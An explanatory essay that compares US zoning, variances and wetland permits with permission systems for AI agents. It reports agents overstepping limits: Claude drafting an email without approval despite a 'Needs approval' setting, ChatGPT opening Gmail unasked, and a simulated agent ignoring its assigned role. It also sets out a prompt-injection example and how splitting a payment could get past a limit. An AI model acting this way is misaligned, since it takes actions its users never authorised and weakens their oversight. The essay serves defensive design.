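# Land-use permits and variances as models for AI agent permissions

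## Land-use permission and AI agent permission: the basic terms

Land-use law is the set of rules governments use to control what people build and do on land. Its main tool in the United States is zoning, in which a city divides its territory into districts and sets the permitted uses and building sizes for each. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions through software, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. The companies that make agents and the people who use them have to decide which actions an agent may take without asking, which need someone's approval first, and what to do when a rule forbids a sensible action. American cities have been deciding the same questions for landowners since the early twentieth century. Few authors have compared the two fields directly, so a parallel between them is an inference unless a named author has drawn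 it.

### Zoning rules, building permits and variances

Much of American zoning goes back to a model law that the US Department of Commerce published for states to copy, *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926). By 1925, nineteen states had already used earlier printings of it in whole or in part. The act lets a city regulate the height and size of buildings, the share of a lot they cover, the density of population and the use of land. Rules may differ between districts, but within a district they must be uniform for each class of building. The drafters explained in a note that owners should know that "all in the same class shall be treated alike".

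A zoning rule governs a site, including whether a shop may open there and how close to the property line it may stand. A building permit covers one structure as drawn in its plans. The City of Stafford, Texas, asks applicants for two sets of plans, which its staff review. It issues a certificate of occupancy only after the building, zoning, engineering and fire officials have all approved. Zoning and construction are checked separately, as small jobs show most clearly. *What activities require a planning and zoning permit?*, from the City of Torrington, Connecticut, lists new flooring and chimney liners as work that needs a building permit but no zoning approval. Under *Zoning compliance permits*, from the City of Ann Arbor, Michigan, a shed of 200 square feet or less needs a zoning permit but no building permit, presumably because even a well-built shed can be in the wrong place.

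A variance is permission for one property to depart from a zoning rule that stays in force for everyone else. If a district requires ten feet between a house and the side boundary, the owner of an awkwardly shaped lot might ask to build seven feet from it. The 1926 act lets a board of adjustment grant a variance where literal enforcement would cause "unnecessary hardship". CALI's *The Zoning System*, a legal teaching text, reprints this wording.

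People often confuse variances with conditional uses, which the zoning code itself allows, but only after case-by-case review and usually with conditions. Cambridge, Massachusetts, calls its version a special permit. According to the City of Cambridge's *Zoning FAQ*, the ordinance states when a project needs a special permit, whereas an owner applies for a variance to do something the ordinance does not allow. An owner can instead petition the City Council to amend the ordinance, which would change the rule for every property the amendment covers.

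### How an agent acts, and what limits it

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A tool call is a single action that an agent requests from its software. The language model at the agent's core produces a request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run, or a sum to send and the account to receive it. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs or refuses it, and passes the result back to the model, which produces the next request. A check can go between the request and the action.

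An agent's abilities depend first on its credentials, the passwords, keys and logins it holds. An agent with no access to the bank account cannot pay anyone. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one way to limit credentials. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, configured secrets are available during environment setup and removed before the agent starts work.

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, is a closed-off part of a computer in which the agent runs. On a user's own machine, Codex can by default write only to the current working folder and a few temporary ones, and has no network access. The operating system enforces these limits, so they apply regardless of what the model outputs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found sandboxes documented for nine. Some of the other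 21 may have sandboxes that aren't documented.

Permission rules are written rules that allow a kind of tool call, forbid it, or require asking someone first. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software checks the rules that forbid, then the rules that require asking, then the rules that allow, and applies the first match. Anthropic stresses that the software enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions to the model can change what it attempts but not what the software lets through. Because the software checks the forbidding rules first, a rule that forbids a whole family of commands overrides a narrower rule that allows one harmless member of that family. The rule list therefore has no equivalent of a zoning variance, and someone who wants an exception has to rewrite the prohibition.

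A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one tool call before it runs. In Claude Code, the prompt shows the command and a short description, and the user's choices include approving the command, rejecting it, or approving it along with future commands of that kind. An automatic reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks tool calls, can take the person's place. Products differ in when they require approval. Staufer and colleagues report that some browser agents stop only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments, while Perplexity's Comet proceeds without further approval after a user gives it a task.

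A setting may also restrict an agent less than its label suggests. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking them, even though it was set to "Needs approval". When they asked why, it responded that it had inferred permission from their request.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, meaning its authorisation to use them. They recommend the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent whose affordances exceed its permissions can do things it has no authority to do. Landowners are always in that position, because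 a zoning code doesn't physically prevent unauthorised building. Agent designers can close part of the gap by withholding credentials for actions the agent isn't permitted to take.

### Two defaults, usually mixed

Under permission by default, people and agents may act without asking unless a rule forbids it. Under prohibition by default, they need approval from someone with authority before they act. Permits presuppose a prohibition. In *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl describe permits as the paperwork and process agencies use to decide whether an otherwise prohibited action may go ahead.

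The legal scholar Richard Epstein objected to this arrangement in the 1990s, calling it "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power". He argued that it invites abuse when a legislature forbids an entire activity and an agency then grants permission on terms it chooses. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2014) concede that the power is vast and open to abuse, but they think the rest of the critique mostly addresses an exaggerated picture of permits, which vary widely in how hard they are to get. A general permit, issued in advance for a whole class of activity and open to anyone who meets its conditions, may involve no paperwork at all. An individual permit, issued after review of one applicant's project, can take months. Epstein's objection also seems weaker when applied to AI agents, because an agent has no prior claim to act comparable to a landowner's claim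 to use the land, though its user has an interest in getting work done without constant interruption.

Most systems mix the defaults. In Cambridge, an owner may start a use marked "yes" for the district by right, meaning without discretionary approval, if the project meets the written standards. Any use that the ordinance does not list is forbidden, including uses its drafters did not think of. Codex's standard local set-up also mixes the defaults. It can freely edit files and run commands in the working folder, but must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network.

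The default can change much faster for agents than for cities. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a mode called "dontAsk" denies any tool call that hasn't already been approved, without prompting anyone. Claude Code also has a mode that skips permission prompts, in which, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, rules forbidding actions still apply but rules allowing them have no effect. Changing one setting can therefore switch the software from denying most actions by default to allowing most of them. Cambridge, by contrast, needs a petition, hearings before two bodies and a City Council vote to amend its zoning ordinance.

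### A purchasing agent and a $3,200 deposit

In a hypothetical example, a small firm uses a purchasing agent that reads invoices, drafts orders and is allowed to pay known suppliers up to $500. The agent requests a tool call to pay a $3,200 deposit to a supplier the firm has never used.

The payment falls outside the rule both because the sum is more than six times the limit and because the payee is not on the list. If payments are prohibited by default, this one is blocked or the owner gets a permission prompt. If payments are permitted by default, with only a handful forbidden by name, it goes through. If the agent's bank login has no limit of its own, the permission rule is also the only protection for the rest of the balance.

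If the owner wants to go ahead, approving this one deposit and leaving the rule unchanged would be like granting a variance. The firm could instead have foreseen such deposits and written a rule that sends each one to the owner, perhaps with a written quote attached, which would be like a conditional use. Or the owner could change the rule itself, as a city council amends an ordinance, but the change would also apply to later payments. Raising the limit to $3,500 would raise it for every known supplier, which the owner may not intend. Adding the new supplier to the list would not permit a single $3,200 payment, but splitting it into seven payments of under $500 each would then comply with the rule.

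In cities, one body grants variances and another amends the zoning code. But a permission prompt like Claude Code's offers both "yes" and "yes, and don't ask again", so the person answering can turn an exception into a standing rule with one keystroke.

### The questions to ask of any permission system

Seven questions bring out how one arrangement differs from another, whether it governs sheds or payments.

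1. What is the default? For the deposit, this decides whether the money moves when no rule covers the case.
2. Who decides? In Cambridge only the Board of Zoning Appeal can grant a variance. In Codex approval requests go to the user, unless someone has switched on the automatic reviewer.
3. By what test? "Known supplier, $500 or less" is a written standard that anyone can check. "Is this deposit wise?" calls for a discretionary decision, one in which the official weighs the case and may refuse even when the written standards are met.
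4. What is recorded? A zoning board may have to make findings, written statements of fact by which it links the evidence to its decision. Codex can log whether a tool call was approved and whether a user or the configuration decided, but it exports no such logs until someone turns the feature on.
5. Who may object? Anyone may comment at a Cambridge zoning hearing, typically for two or three minutes. A permission prompt normally reaches one person.
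6. What does silence mean? A special act for Tampa, Florida, quoted in the court case *Clarke v. Morgan*, treated a planning commission that made no recommendation on a proposed change within 30 days as having approved it. That is deemed approval, which takes effect because the authority did not answer in time. Codex works the other way: if its automatic reviewer times out, the action does not run.
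7. What happens after a breach? Cambridge has a commissioner who enforces the ordinance. For agents the nearest common equivalent is a stop button, which Staufer and colleagues found documented for 20 of 30 products. Stopping the purchasing agent would not bring back the deposit.

### Three differences that could break the comparison

A review that is tolerable for one house may be useless for a million tool calls, because agents act in seconds and in great numbers. Cambridge has 65 days to open a hearing on a special permit and another 90 to decide. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. Land-use and environmental agencies have also faced large numbers of cases, though at a slower pace. Biber and Ruhl note that the US Environmental Protection Agency once estimated that six million sources of greenhouse gases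 might need permits under the Clean Air Act. The agency tried to defer the requirement for nearly all of them. Industry groups sued, and Biber and Ruhl think they were partly gambling that a duty to regulate every source would make the system collapse.

Many of an agent's actions can also be undone, while most buildings stay up. Cambridge has a category, "legally nonconforming", for structures that met the rules when they were built but break the current ones. Of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from customers' use of its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That suggests that correcting mistakes afterwards could replace a good deal of advance approval. But Claude itself classified the calls, nearly half of them came from software engineering, and counting single calls gives heavy weight to long runs of small file edits. Even 0.8% of the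 sample is about 8,000 actions, and paying a deposit to a stranger may well be irreversible too.

People affected by an AI agent's action often never learn of it. Neighbours can see a building going up, and the 1926 act requires a public hearing, with at least 15 days' notice, before a zoning rule takes effect. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that an AI is acting. Six agents mimicked ordinary human browsing when they visited websites. The supplier that receives the $3,200 may never find out that software chose it, and the regular supplier that lost the order is even less likely to know there was a decision to contest.

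## Zoning use tables and written policies for agents

American zoning rules decide most land-use questions in advance. An owner with an ordinary project can look up whether the district allows it, which leaves officials free to deal with unusual projects. Written permission rules for AI agents work the same way, and both kinds of rules run into trouble when someone proposes a use, or an agent tries an action, that nobody thought to list.

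### From New York in 1916 to *Euclid v. Ambler*

Before 1916, American cities regulated land use mostly by barring certain trades from certain areas. Los Angeles, for example, barred laundries from three residential districts in 1904. New York was the first to regulate the use, height and bulk of buildings across an entire city, partly in response to the Equitable Building, which went up in Manhattan in 1915. According to Louisiana State University's law school, the building put 1.2 million square feet of floor on slightly less than an acre and blocked the light to several acres north of it. The state legislature gave New York's Board of Estimate the power to regulate height, area and use, and in July the board adopted the City of New York's *Building Zone Resolution* (1916).

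*The Preparation of Zoning Ordinances* (1931), a U.S. Department of Commerce guide for local officials, describes about five years of work on a city's zoning: a two-year study of tall buildings, then the drafting of the state law, then two years spent mapping what already stood in the city. The guide recommends that other cities be just as thorough. It calls copying another city's building code bad practice and copying its zoning ordinance "much worse", because a building code is the same all over town, whereas zoning rules differ by district and have to fit the blocks they govern. A firm that adopts a stock list of agent permissions probably runs a similar risk, since whoever wrote the list knew nothing about the firm's suppliers.

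Zoning spread quickly. The Department of Commerce counted 48 zoned cities and towns in September 1921 and at least 425 by January 1926. The drafters of its model act called different rules for different districts "the essence of zoning". Under the act, the rules have to follow a comprehensive plan. The drafters wanted the rules to be open to change, so that zoning would not become a "strait-jacket", but they also wanted owners to be able to rely on them. A council can therefore amend the rules by majority vote, unless the owners of 20% of either the affected land or the lots just behind or opposite it sign a protest. The amendment then needs the votes of three-quarters of the whole council. Thirty-six states had used the act in whole or in part by 1931. The American Planning Association's *Standard State Zoning Enabling Act and Standard City Planning Enabling Act* notes that in many states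 the 1920s model laws still supply the institutional structure.

The constitutionality of zoning remained in doubt until 1926. Ambler Realty had sued the village of Euclid, Ohio, for zoning its land residential, arguing that it could have leased the land to industry for far more and that the village had in effect taken its property without paying. The trial court agreed, partly because it saw zoning as a tool for separating people by class. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.*, the US Supreme Court reversed the decision and upheld zoning as a way to prevent nuisances. The Court held that judges should defer to the legislature when the classification of a use is fairly debatable.

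That deference gives great power to whoever writes the categories. The trial court's worry was reasonable, because several cities had zoned openly by race until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1917, and a neutral-looking list could have a similar effect. Many of the laundries that Los Angeles barred, for example, had Chinese owners.

### One row, three districts

The New York resolution created three kinds of use district. In a residence district, owners could build only for eight groups of uses, such as dwellings, churches, schools and railroad passenger stations. In a business district, the resolution as amended in 1917 barred 44 named trades, from ammonia manufacture to tar waterproofing, and allowed most others. An unrestricted district had no use rules. The same law therefore prohibited uses by default in some districts and permitted them by default in others, sometimes on opposite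 sides of a street.

Modern codes often arrange such rules as a use table, with uses down the side, districts across the top, and a mark in each cell. New York wrote its rules in prose, but they fit the same grid:

| Use | Residence district | Business district | Unrestricted district |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | By right | By right | By right |
| Telephone exchange | Conditional | By right | By right |
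| Garage for more than five vehicles | Conditional | Conditional | By right |
| Soap factory | Prohibited | Prohibited | By right |

The garage row shows that one word in a cell can stand for several conditions. In an unrestricted district, the owner needs no permission for the use. In a business district the garage is barred, but the Board of Appeals may allow it if the same stretch of street, between two intersections, already has such a garage or a stable for more than five horses, or if the owners of 80% of the frontage that the board considers immediately affected have filed their consent. In a residence district, the board may allow it only with the neighbours' consent. The board must first give public notice and hold a hearing, and a permit based on consent must fix the garage's maximum size.

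The owner of a soap factory doesn't have that option. Apart from a variance, the owner could apply only for a temporary permit of up to two years in an undeveloped part of the city.

### Uses nobody listed

The 1916 rules do not list data centres, but in a business district they allow any use they do not bar. A small data centre could therefore open there if it met two general limits. Manufacturing may take up only part of a building, normally a quarter of the floor space, and no use may be "noxious or offensive" because of odour, dust, smoke, gas or noise. Cooling fans might break the second limit, but someone would have to decide how loud is offensive.

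In a residence district, the same gap in the list works against the applicant, because the data centre is prohibited unless the board finds it "in keeping with" the uses listed for such districts. The applicant could point out that a data centre stores information, as a library does, and makes less noise than a railroad station. Neighbours could reply that people visit libraries and stations, while a data centre is a windowless box. The answer depends on which features the board thinks matter.

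Current codes handle unlisted uses differently. Cambridge forbids any use its ordinance does not list, so a new kind of business may have to wait for an amendment. Other codes let a planning official rule that an unlisted use is similar to a listed one and treat them alike. This is much quicker than an amendment, but the official can appear to be just looking something up when they are actually exercising discretion.

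### Uses older than the rule

New York City let existing uses continue even where they broke the new district rules. Lawyers now call these nonconforming uses. A soap factory operating in a business district in July 1916 could keep making soap. Its owner could not enlarge the building but could reconstruct it, up to half its value excluding the foundations, as long as the work was not combined with a switch from soap to glue.

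The drafters at the Department of Commerce called leaving existing uses alone "the almost universal practice", but they kept any such guarantee out of the model act so that a city could still deal with an isolated bad case. Later codes commonly end a nonconforming use once the owner abandons it or a fire or storm destroys most of the building. Some instead set a deadline intended to give the owner time to recover the investment. Property-rights groups object that the owner gets no compensation, and such deadlines are unconstitutional in some states.

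The argument for letting owners continue old uses after a zoning change is that they spent money when the law allowed those uses. An AI agent has spent nothing, so a firm that tightens its rules has little reason to let the agent keep an old permission. Someone else may have relied on that permission, such as a supplier who has already bought materials for a standing order. The firm can still withdraw the permission at once and have a person complete the order.

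### A use table for the purchasing agent

The small firm from the earlier example could write its own table, using the supplier's status in place of the zoning district. In this table, "conditional" would mean that the owner sees a written quote and approves the payment.

| Action | Known supplier | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | By right | By right |
| Draft an order | By right | By right |
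| Pay $500 or less | By right | Conditional |
| Pay more than $500, up to $5,000 | Conditional | Conditional |
| Pay more than $5,000 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The $3,200 deposit now has a cell, and it waits for the owner.

Suppose the agent next finds a supplier that offers a discount to customers with a credit account, and tries to open one. It has to fill in a form, give the firm's tax number and accept terms that include a $10,000 credit limit. No money moves that day, and the table has no row for opening a credit account.

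The agent has to stop if the firm runs its table like a residence district, but it may open the account if the firm runs the table like a business district and bars only large payments. An official ruling by resemblance could match the request to more than one row. Filling in the form is a bit like drafting an order, which the agent may do by right. But every later order on the account would create a debt without a payment, so none of the payment limits would apply. The closest match is arguably a payment of the whole $10,000, which the table prohibits.

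That question may never come up, because the software receives a request to submit a form on a website, not a request to "open a credit account". If the firm has allowed web forms so that the agent can ask for quotes, the agent can also open the account by right, without anyone reviewing it. A zoning inspector, by contrast, can visit a building permitted as a storage shed and see from the customers that it is being used as a shop.

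Ibrahim and Li (2026) conclude in *Overlaying Governance* that listing every allowed operation is infeasible, because agents can produce actions nobody listed in advance. They prefer to limit the resources an agent can reach, for instance by letting it edit proposals but not budgets, and to reuse the permissions an organisation already has. An employee's assistant would then inherit the employee's rights to documents. If the firm's purchasing clerk never had authority to sign credit agreements, the agent shouldn't have it either. This works best inside the firm's own systems, where software can check the clerk's rights, but the credit form is on the supplier's website.

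The firm could instead write a rule about effects, like New York's clause on noxious uses. "Nothing that creates a debt" would cover credit accounts, leases and subscriptions without naming any of them. But to apply a rule this broad, a person or a second AI model would have to judge what each action does.

### Two proposals to treat AI like a city

A few people have explicitly modelled AI rules on zoning. Xie (2025), in *AI Contextual Framework*, sorts deployments into three zones. AI may be used broadly in adaptation zones, which cover rule-based, data-heavy work with little personal contact, such as predictive maintenance and supply chains. In non-adaptation zones, such as psychotherapy and palliative care, AI must not replace human judgement. In hybrid zones, which include medical diagnosis and educational assessment, AI may support a human decision but not take it over.

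The proposal makes a fair case that the same system can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. But sectors are broad, like large zoning districts. A purchasing agent seems to belong in the adaptation zone with supply chains, but that does not settle whether it may open a credit account or drop a family business that has supplied the firm for thirty years.

Xie also leaves to future work which bodies would decide on the three zones and how they would resolve disputes over classification. Such matters take up much of the text of land-use law, including five of the nine sections in the 1926 model act, which deal with procedure, changes, the zoning commission, the board of adjustment and enforcement. An owner who thinks an official has misclassified a project can appeal to the board, where four of the five members must vote to overturn the official. The owner can then petition a court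 within 30 days.

Alexandros Washburn, a former chief urban designer of New York City, expects ever longer rulebooks for AI to fail in the same way as the city's 1961 zoning code. Common Edge's *An Urban Designer Wants to Civilize AI the Way Cities Create Citizens* recounts the argument from Washburn's 2026 book, *Chatting With Barbarians*. Washburn admires the 1916 zoning resolution but faults the 1961 code that replaced it. The code gave each lot a floor area ratio, which limits how much floor space an owner may build relative to the size of the lot. It also sorted uses so finely that it distinguished haberdashery from millinery. Pennsylvania Station, a low building on an enormous site, had far less floor space than its ratio of 10 allowed, and a struggling railroad had it torn down. Washburn's phrase for this is "collapse is not choice". Washburn argues that finer rules leave people fewer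 real options and do nothing to form their judgement.

The 1916 resolution barred 44 trades from business districts and listed glue makers separately from starch makers, although Common Edge writes that the law did not tell developers what could be built where. The resolution also let an owner build a tower of any height on a quarter of a lot if it stood far enough back from the street, so the railroad was presumably passing up a lot of floor space long before 1961. The new formula may have made the loss easier to calculate, but it probably did not decide the matter by itself.

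Washburn's MetaGotham simulates part of Manhattan with AI agents, each given a short written "constitution" that defines its role. One agent was supposed to build for the long term, but it kept trading parcels of land instead, because trading was profitable in the simulation and building was expensive. Washburn concludes that the environment's incentives overrode the agent's rule.

The agent had only an instruction to the model, though, and nothing in the review suggests that any software would have refused a trade. The result also comes from one agent in one simulation, so it supports a narrower claim, that a written role does not keep an agent on its task when other behavior is rewarded. That is a reason to put important limits in permission rules that software enforces, rather than in instructions. It is weaker evidence against such enforced rules. A firm may also be happy for its purchasing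 agent to have fewer options.

### How Progent's rules work

A number of research systems aim to put limits on a model where the model's output cannot override them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that places a check between an agent and its tools. The check is mainly meant to counter indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email.

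A Progent rule has four parts: an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's inputs, and a fallback for calls that the software blocks. One rule in their example allows the agent to send a Slack message when the recipient is "alice". When the agent requests a tool call, the software does the following:

1. It collects the rules that concern that tool.
2. It puts the forbidding rules ahead of the allowing ones.
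3. It compares the inputs of the call with each rule's conditions and applies the first rule that fits.
4. If no rule fits, it blocks the call.

In the example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to comply, but no rule allows it to send email, so the software blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent then completes the task by posting its summary to "alice", which the Slack rule allows.

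Writing new rules by hand for every task would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. In the example, the first policy allows only a search for the to-do email. Once the agent reads the list and finds that it will also need Slack, the model proposes adding it.

Letting a model rewrite the rules is risky because the model may also have read the attacker's email. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool calls that the current one forbids. Any other change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that can establish whether a logical formula holds for every possible input, makes the comparison without a language model. Limiting Slack messages to "alice" takes effect automatically,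 but adding Slack in the first place needs approval, as would adding email after the attack. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted actions can shrink automatically but needs approval to grow.

It resembles a sensible division of labour in a planning office, where a clerk may tighten a permit but only the board may loosen one. This comparison is an inference, and real planning offices divide authority less neatly.

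On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both cases the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was fairly easy to fool. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent.

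These figures are weak evidence about monotonic confinement itself. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion in the main tests, so the solver's check stopped nothing. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed that policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. But the researchers assumed a reviewer who never allows payments to arbitrary recipients and never adds a malicious address, and few offices have a reviewer that reliable. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so a human reviewer would at least have few requests to check.

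*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses an earlier version of Progent, warns that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that the defence depends on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver addresses the second problem only if somebody rejects the bad expansions.

One comparison in the tests suggests that, at least for agents, finer rules can leave more room to act, which bears on Washburn's complaint about fine rules. A cruder defence kept the tools that a task needed and removed the others, without checking how the agent used them. It let through more attacks than Progent did and interfered with more legitimate work. If a rule can allow messages to "alice" but not to strangers, the messaging tool can stay available; otherwise the designer has to allow messages to everyone or remove the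 tool.

For the purchasing agent, a Progent rule could allow payments of $500 or less to payees on the supplier list. The $3,200 deposit fails both conditions. Depending on the fallback, Progent then stops the agent, refers the decision to the user, or returns an error. The default is an error message with the instruction to "try other tools or arguments". This helps when an agent has made a slip, but here it could prompt the agent to try the seven small payments described earlier. Each rule checks one call at a time and cannot add up earlier ones, so if the supplier is on the list by then, all seven would pass unless the model that updates the policy happened to tighten it after the first.

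Progent would handle the credit account better if the agent applied through a dedicated tool, because no rule would mention that tool and the software would block the call. But Progent does not cover agents that work by clicking on a screen, which is how many people would have an agent fill in a supplier's form. It also doesn't help when an attacker merely persuades an agent to prefer one permitted product over another, which is a serious gap for an agent whose job is choosing suppliers. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases, including two tasks from AgentDojo.

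### Who can change the rules afterwards

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research systems, including Progent, that give individual users some say over permissions. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement. Each quality appeared in 11 or 12 of the systems, but no system had all three.

The researchers who built these systems put great care into the first version of the rules, but only six of the 21 systems clearly let a user change or revoke a permission after first setting it. Two of those six allow this only between sessions. Two other systems learn from a user's decisions to allow or deny an action, but give the user no way to undo what they have learned. The drafters of the 1926 act assumed that the first version of the zoning rules would be wrong somewhere, and devoted a section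 to changing it.

Commercial agents did better at this, with some odd exceptions. Once a user had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without it, but the old session kept it, and the user could reopen that session at any time. The old session's access is like a nonconforming use in zoning, except that nobody decided to protect it.

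In other respects, the products tended towards extremes. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. In its agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. Codex users could turn its automatic reviewer on or off only for all tools at once. These products often resembled a use table with a single column, in which either every entry is "conditional" or every entry is "by right".

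The two researchers could not see the products' code. Companies update these products often, so particular faults may be gone by now. The finding about the 21 research systems is based on published designs, so it should stay accurate longer.

### Permission from the other side

The agent's user or the user's firm sets all the rules described so far. The credit form belongs to the supplier, who may have preferences about whether software fills it in. Website owners currently have few ways to express such preferences other than blocking all automated visitors.

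Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which a site's owner would publish at a standard address for agents to read. Each rule allows or forbids an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on a specified part of the page. The owner can attach conditions to a rule. One example lets an agent click a "post" button at most ten times an hour, and another requires a human to confirm before the agent follows any link. A separate section gives plain-English guidelines for conduct that can't be tied to a single button, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users.

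The hourly limit restricts repetition, which Progent's individual rules cannot do. Marro and colleagues observe that harm often comes from scale, since one automated form submission is fine but hundreds a second may overwhelm a server.

With such a file in place, an agent would need permission from both the site and its own firm. Similarly, a tenant who wants to turn a flat into a dental surgery needs zoning that allows the use and a landlord who agrees to it. The supplier might welcome credit applications from agents because it wants the business, while the firm's own table forbids them. Or the firm might allow a $300 purchase from a site whose owner does not let agents buy. Marro and colleagues do not want a site's file to override the user. They expect agents to check a site's guidelines against their own policies and the user's intentions, partly because a hostile site could use the plain-English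 section for prompt injection.

Under the 1926 act, when zoning and another law set different standards for the same building, the higher standard governs. A similar rule would suit agents. An action would go ahead only if both the firm and the site allowed it, and the agent would have to meet any condition set by either.

Meeting the site's conditions would be voluntary, though. The proposal is modeled on robots.txt, the file websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Major search engines generally respect it, but many companies that scrape the web for data do not. An agent's browser software could enforce the rules about buttons and forms, but a developer could switch that check off. If the supplier's file requires a human to confirm each credit application, the supplier cannot tell from the submitted form whether anyone did.

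## Wetland permits in the United States: one permit for a class or one for each project

A use table determines whether someone may do something, but usually not how many times. The number matters little for soap factories but a great deal for small acts whose harm adds up, which American wetland law deals with all the time. One driveway across a stream or one short sea wall does little damage, but landowners carry out tens of thousands of small jobs in wetlands and other waters every year.

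### Section 404 and its two routes

Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, prohibits by default putting soil, rock or other fill into the waters it covers, which include many wetlands. Anyone who wants to do so needs authorisation from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, even to fill covered wetlands on their own land. The act exempts a few activities, such as building some farm and forest roads.

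An owner can apply for an individual permit, in which case the Corps invites public comment and reviews the project's effects on the environment and the broader public interest. If a general permit covers the work, the owner can rely on that instead. Nationwide permits are general permits that the Corps issues for the whole country. They cover classes of similar projects that do minimal harm, both individually and combined.

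The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) contains the 57 permits now in force, which took effect on March 15, 2026. They cover work ranging from mooring buoys to surface coal mines, and the one for commercial buildings now lists AI data centres among its examples. The Corps expects owners to use the permits about 53,000 times a year, including nearly 32,000 times without having to notify the Corps.

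The general route is faster and costs applicants less. In fiscal year 2024 the Corps took an average of 55 days to answer a notice under a nationwide permit and 253 days to process a standard individual permit. For projects that affect up to three acres of wetland, it estimates that an applicant spends $5,289 to $17,631 under a nationwide permit and $21,157 to $42,314 on an individual one. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which speaks for small businesses within the federal government, describes the nationwide route as four times cheaper. That matches the low end of the ranges, but at the high end the ratio is only 2.4. The dollar figures are also dated, because the Corps produced them by adjusting a 2001 estimate for inflation.

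An older study, published by the economists David Sunding and David Zilberman in 2002, found a much larger difference in cost. The average applicant spent 788 days and $271,596 on an individual permit, against 313 days and $28,915 on a nationwide one, not counting spending on mitigation or design changes. The Corps starts counting days only when it has a complete application, so the gap between its 253 days and the study's 788 is not evidence that the process has sped up. All these comparisons probably overstate what one project would save by switching to a nationwide permit, because the projects that need individual permits tend to be larger and more complicated.

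### How a nationwide permit works

Suppose a developer wants to build a small data centre on land that includes an inland wetland. The permit for commercial buildings allows the project to destroy up to half an acre of it. Only permanent damage counts toward that limit, and the developer can't subtract new wetland created elsewhere. A project that would destroy 0.6 acres needs an individual permit.

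This permit always requires advance notice, which the Corps estimates takes 11 hours to prepare. The developer describes the project, maps the wetlands and, if the loss exceeds a tenth of an acre, explains how to compensate for it or why no compensation is needed. The Corps has 30 days to point out anything missing. Once the notice is complete, the developer may start work if 45 days pass without an answer, which is a form of deemed approval. But if the work might affect an endangered species or a historic property, the developer has to wait for a written reply.

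During the 45 days, the district engineer, the Corps official in charge locally, can add conditions or require an individual permit. The engineer can do this if the project would cause more than minimal harm, or if it raises any other concern that the engineer thinks the public interest requires the Corps to address. After that, officials can still suspend or revoke the permission, but they have to follow a set procedure.

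Regional officials can add conditions to a nationwide permit, but only ones that make it stricter. A district engineer can waive a limit only if the permit allows it, and must explain the decision in writing.

Every nationwide permit expires within five years unless the Corps reissues it. Biber and Ruhl point out that revoking one early requires a public hearing, while letting it expire requires no procedure. Builders dislike the deadline because some of them get approval late in the five years and then face new terms before or during construction. The SBA Office of Advocacy therefore wants the five years to run from the start of work.

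It also calls for the Corps to turn to nationwide permits first and to reconsider the half-acre limits, which appear nowhere in the act and, according to home builders, exclude some projects that do minimal harm. The limits probably do exclude such projects, but a permit that people may use without telling anyone needs limits they can check for themselves. An owner can measure half an acre without having to judge whether harm is minimal.

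The Corps argues that the faster route also encourages owners to shrink their projects. In fiscal year 2023, 74% of the fill projects it confirmed under nationwide permits affected less than a tenth of an acre. This is weak evidence, since small projects may be common anyway. Owners who do shrink their projects may also be trying to stay under a tenth of an acre, where several permits start to require notice and questions of compensation arise.

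### What the power to refuse allows

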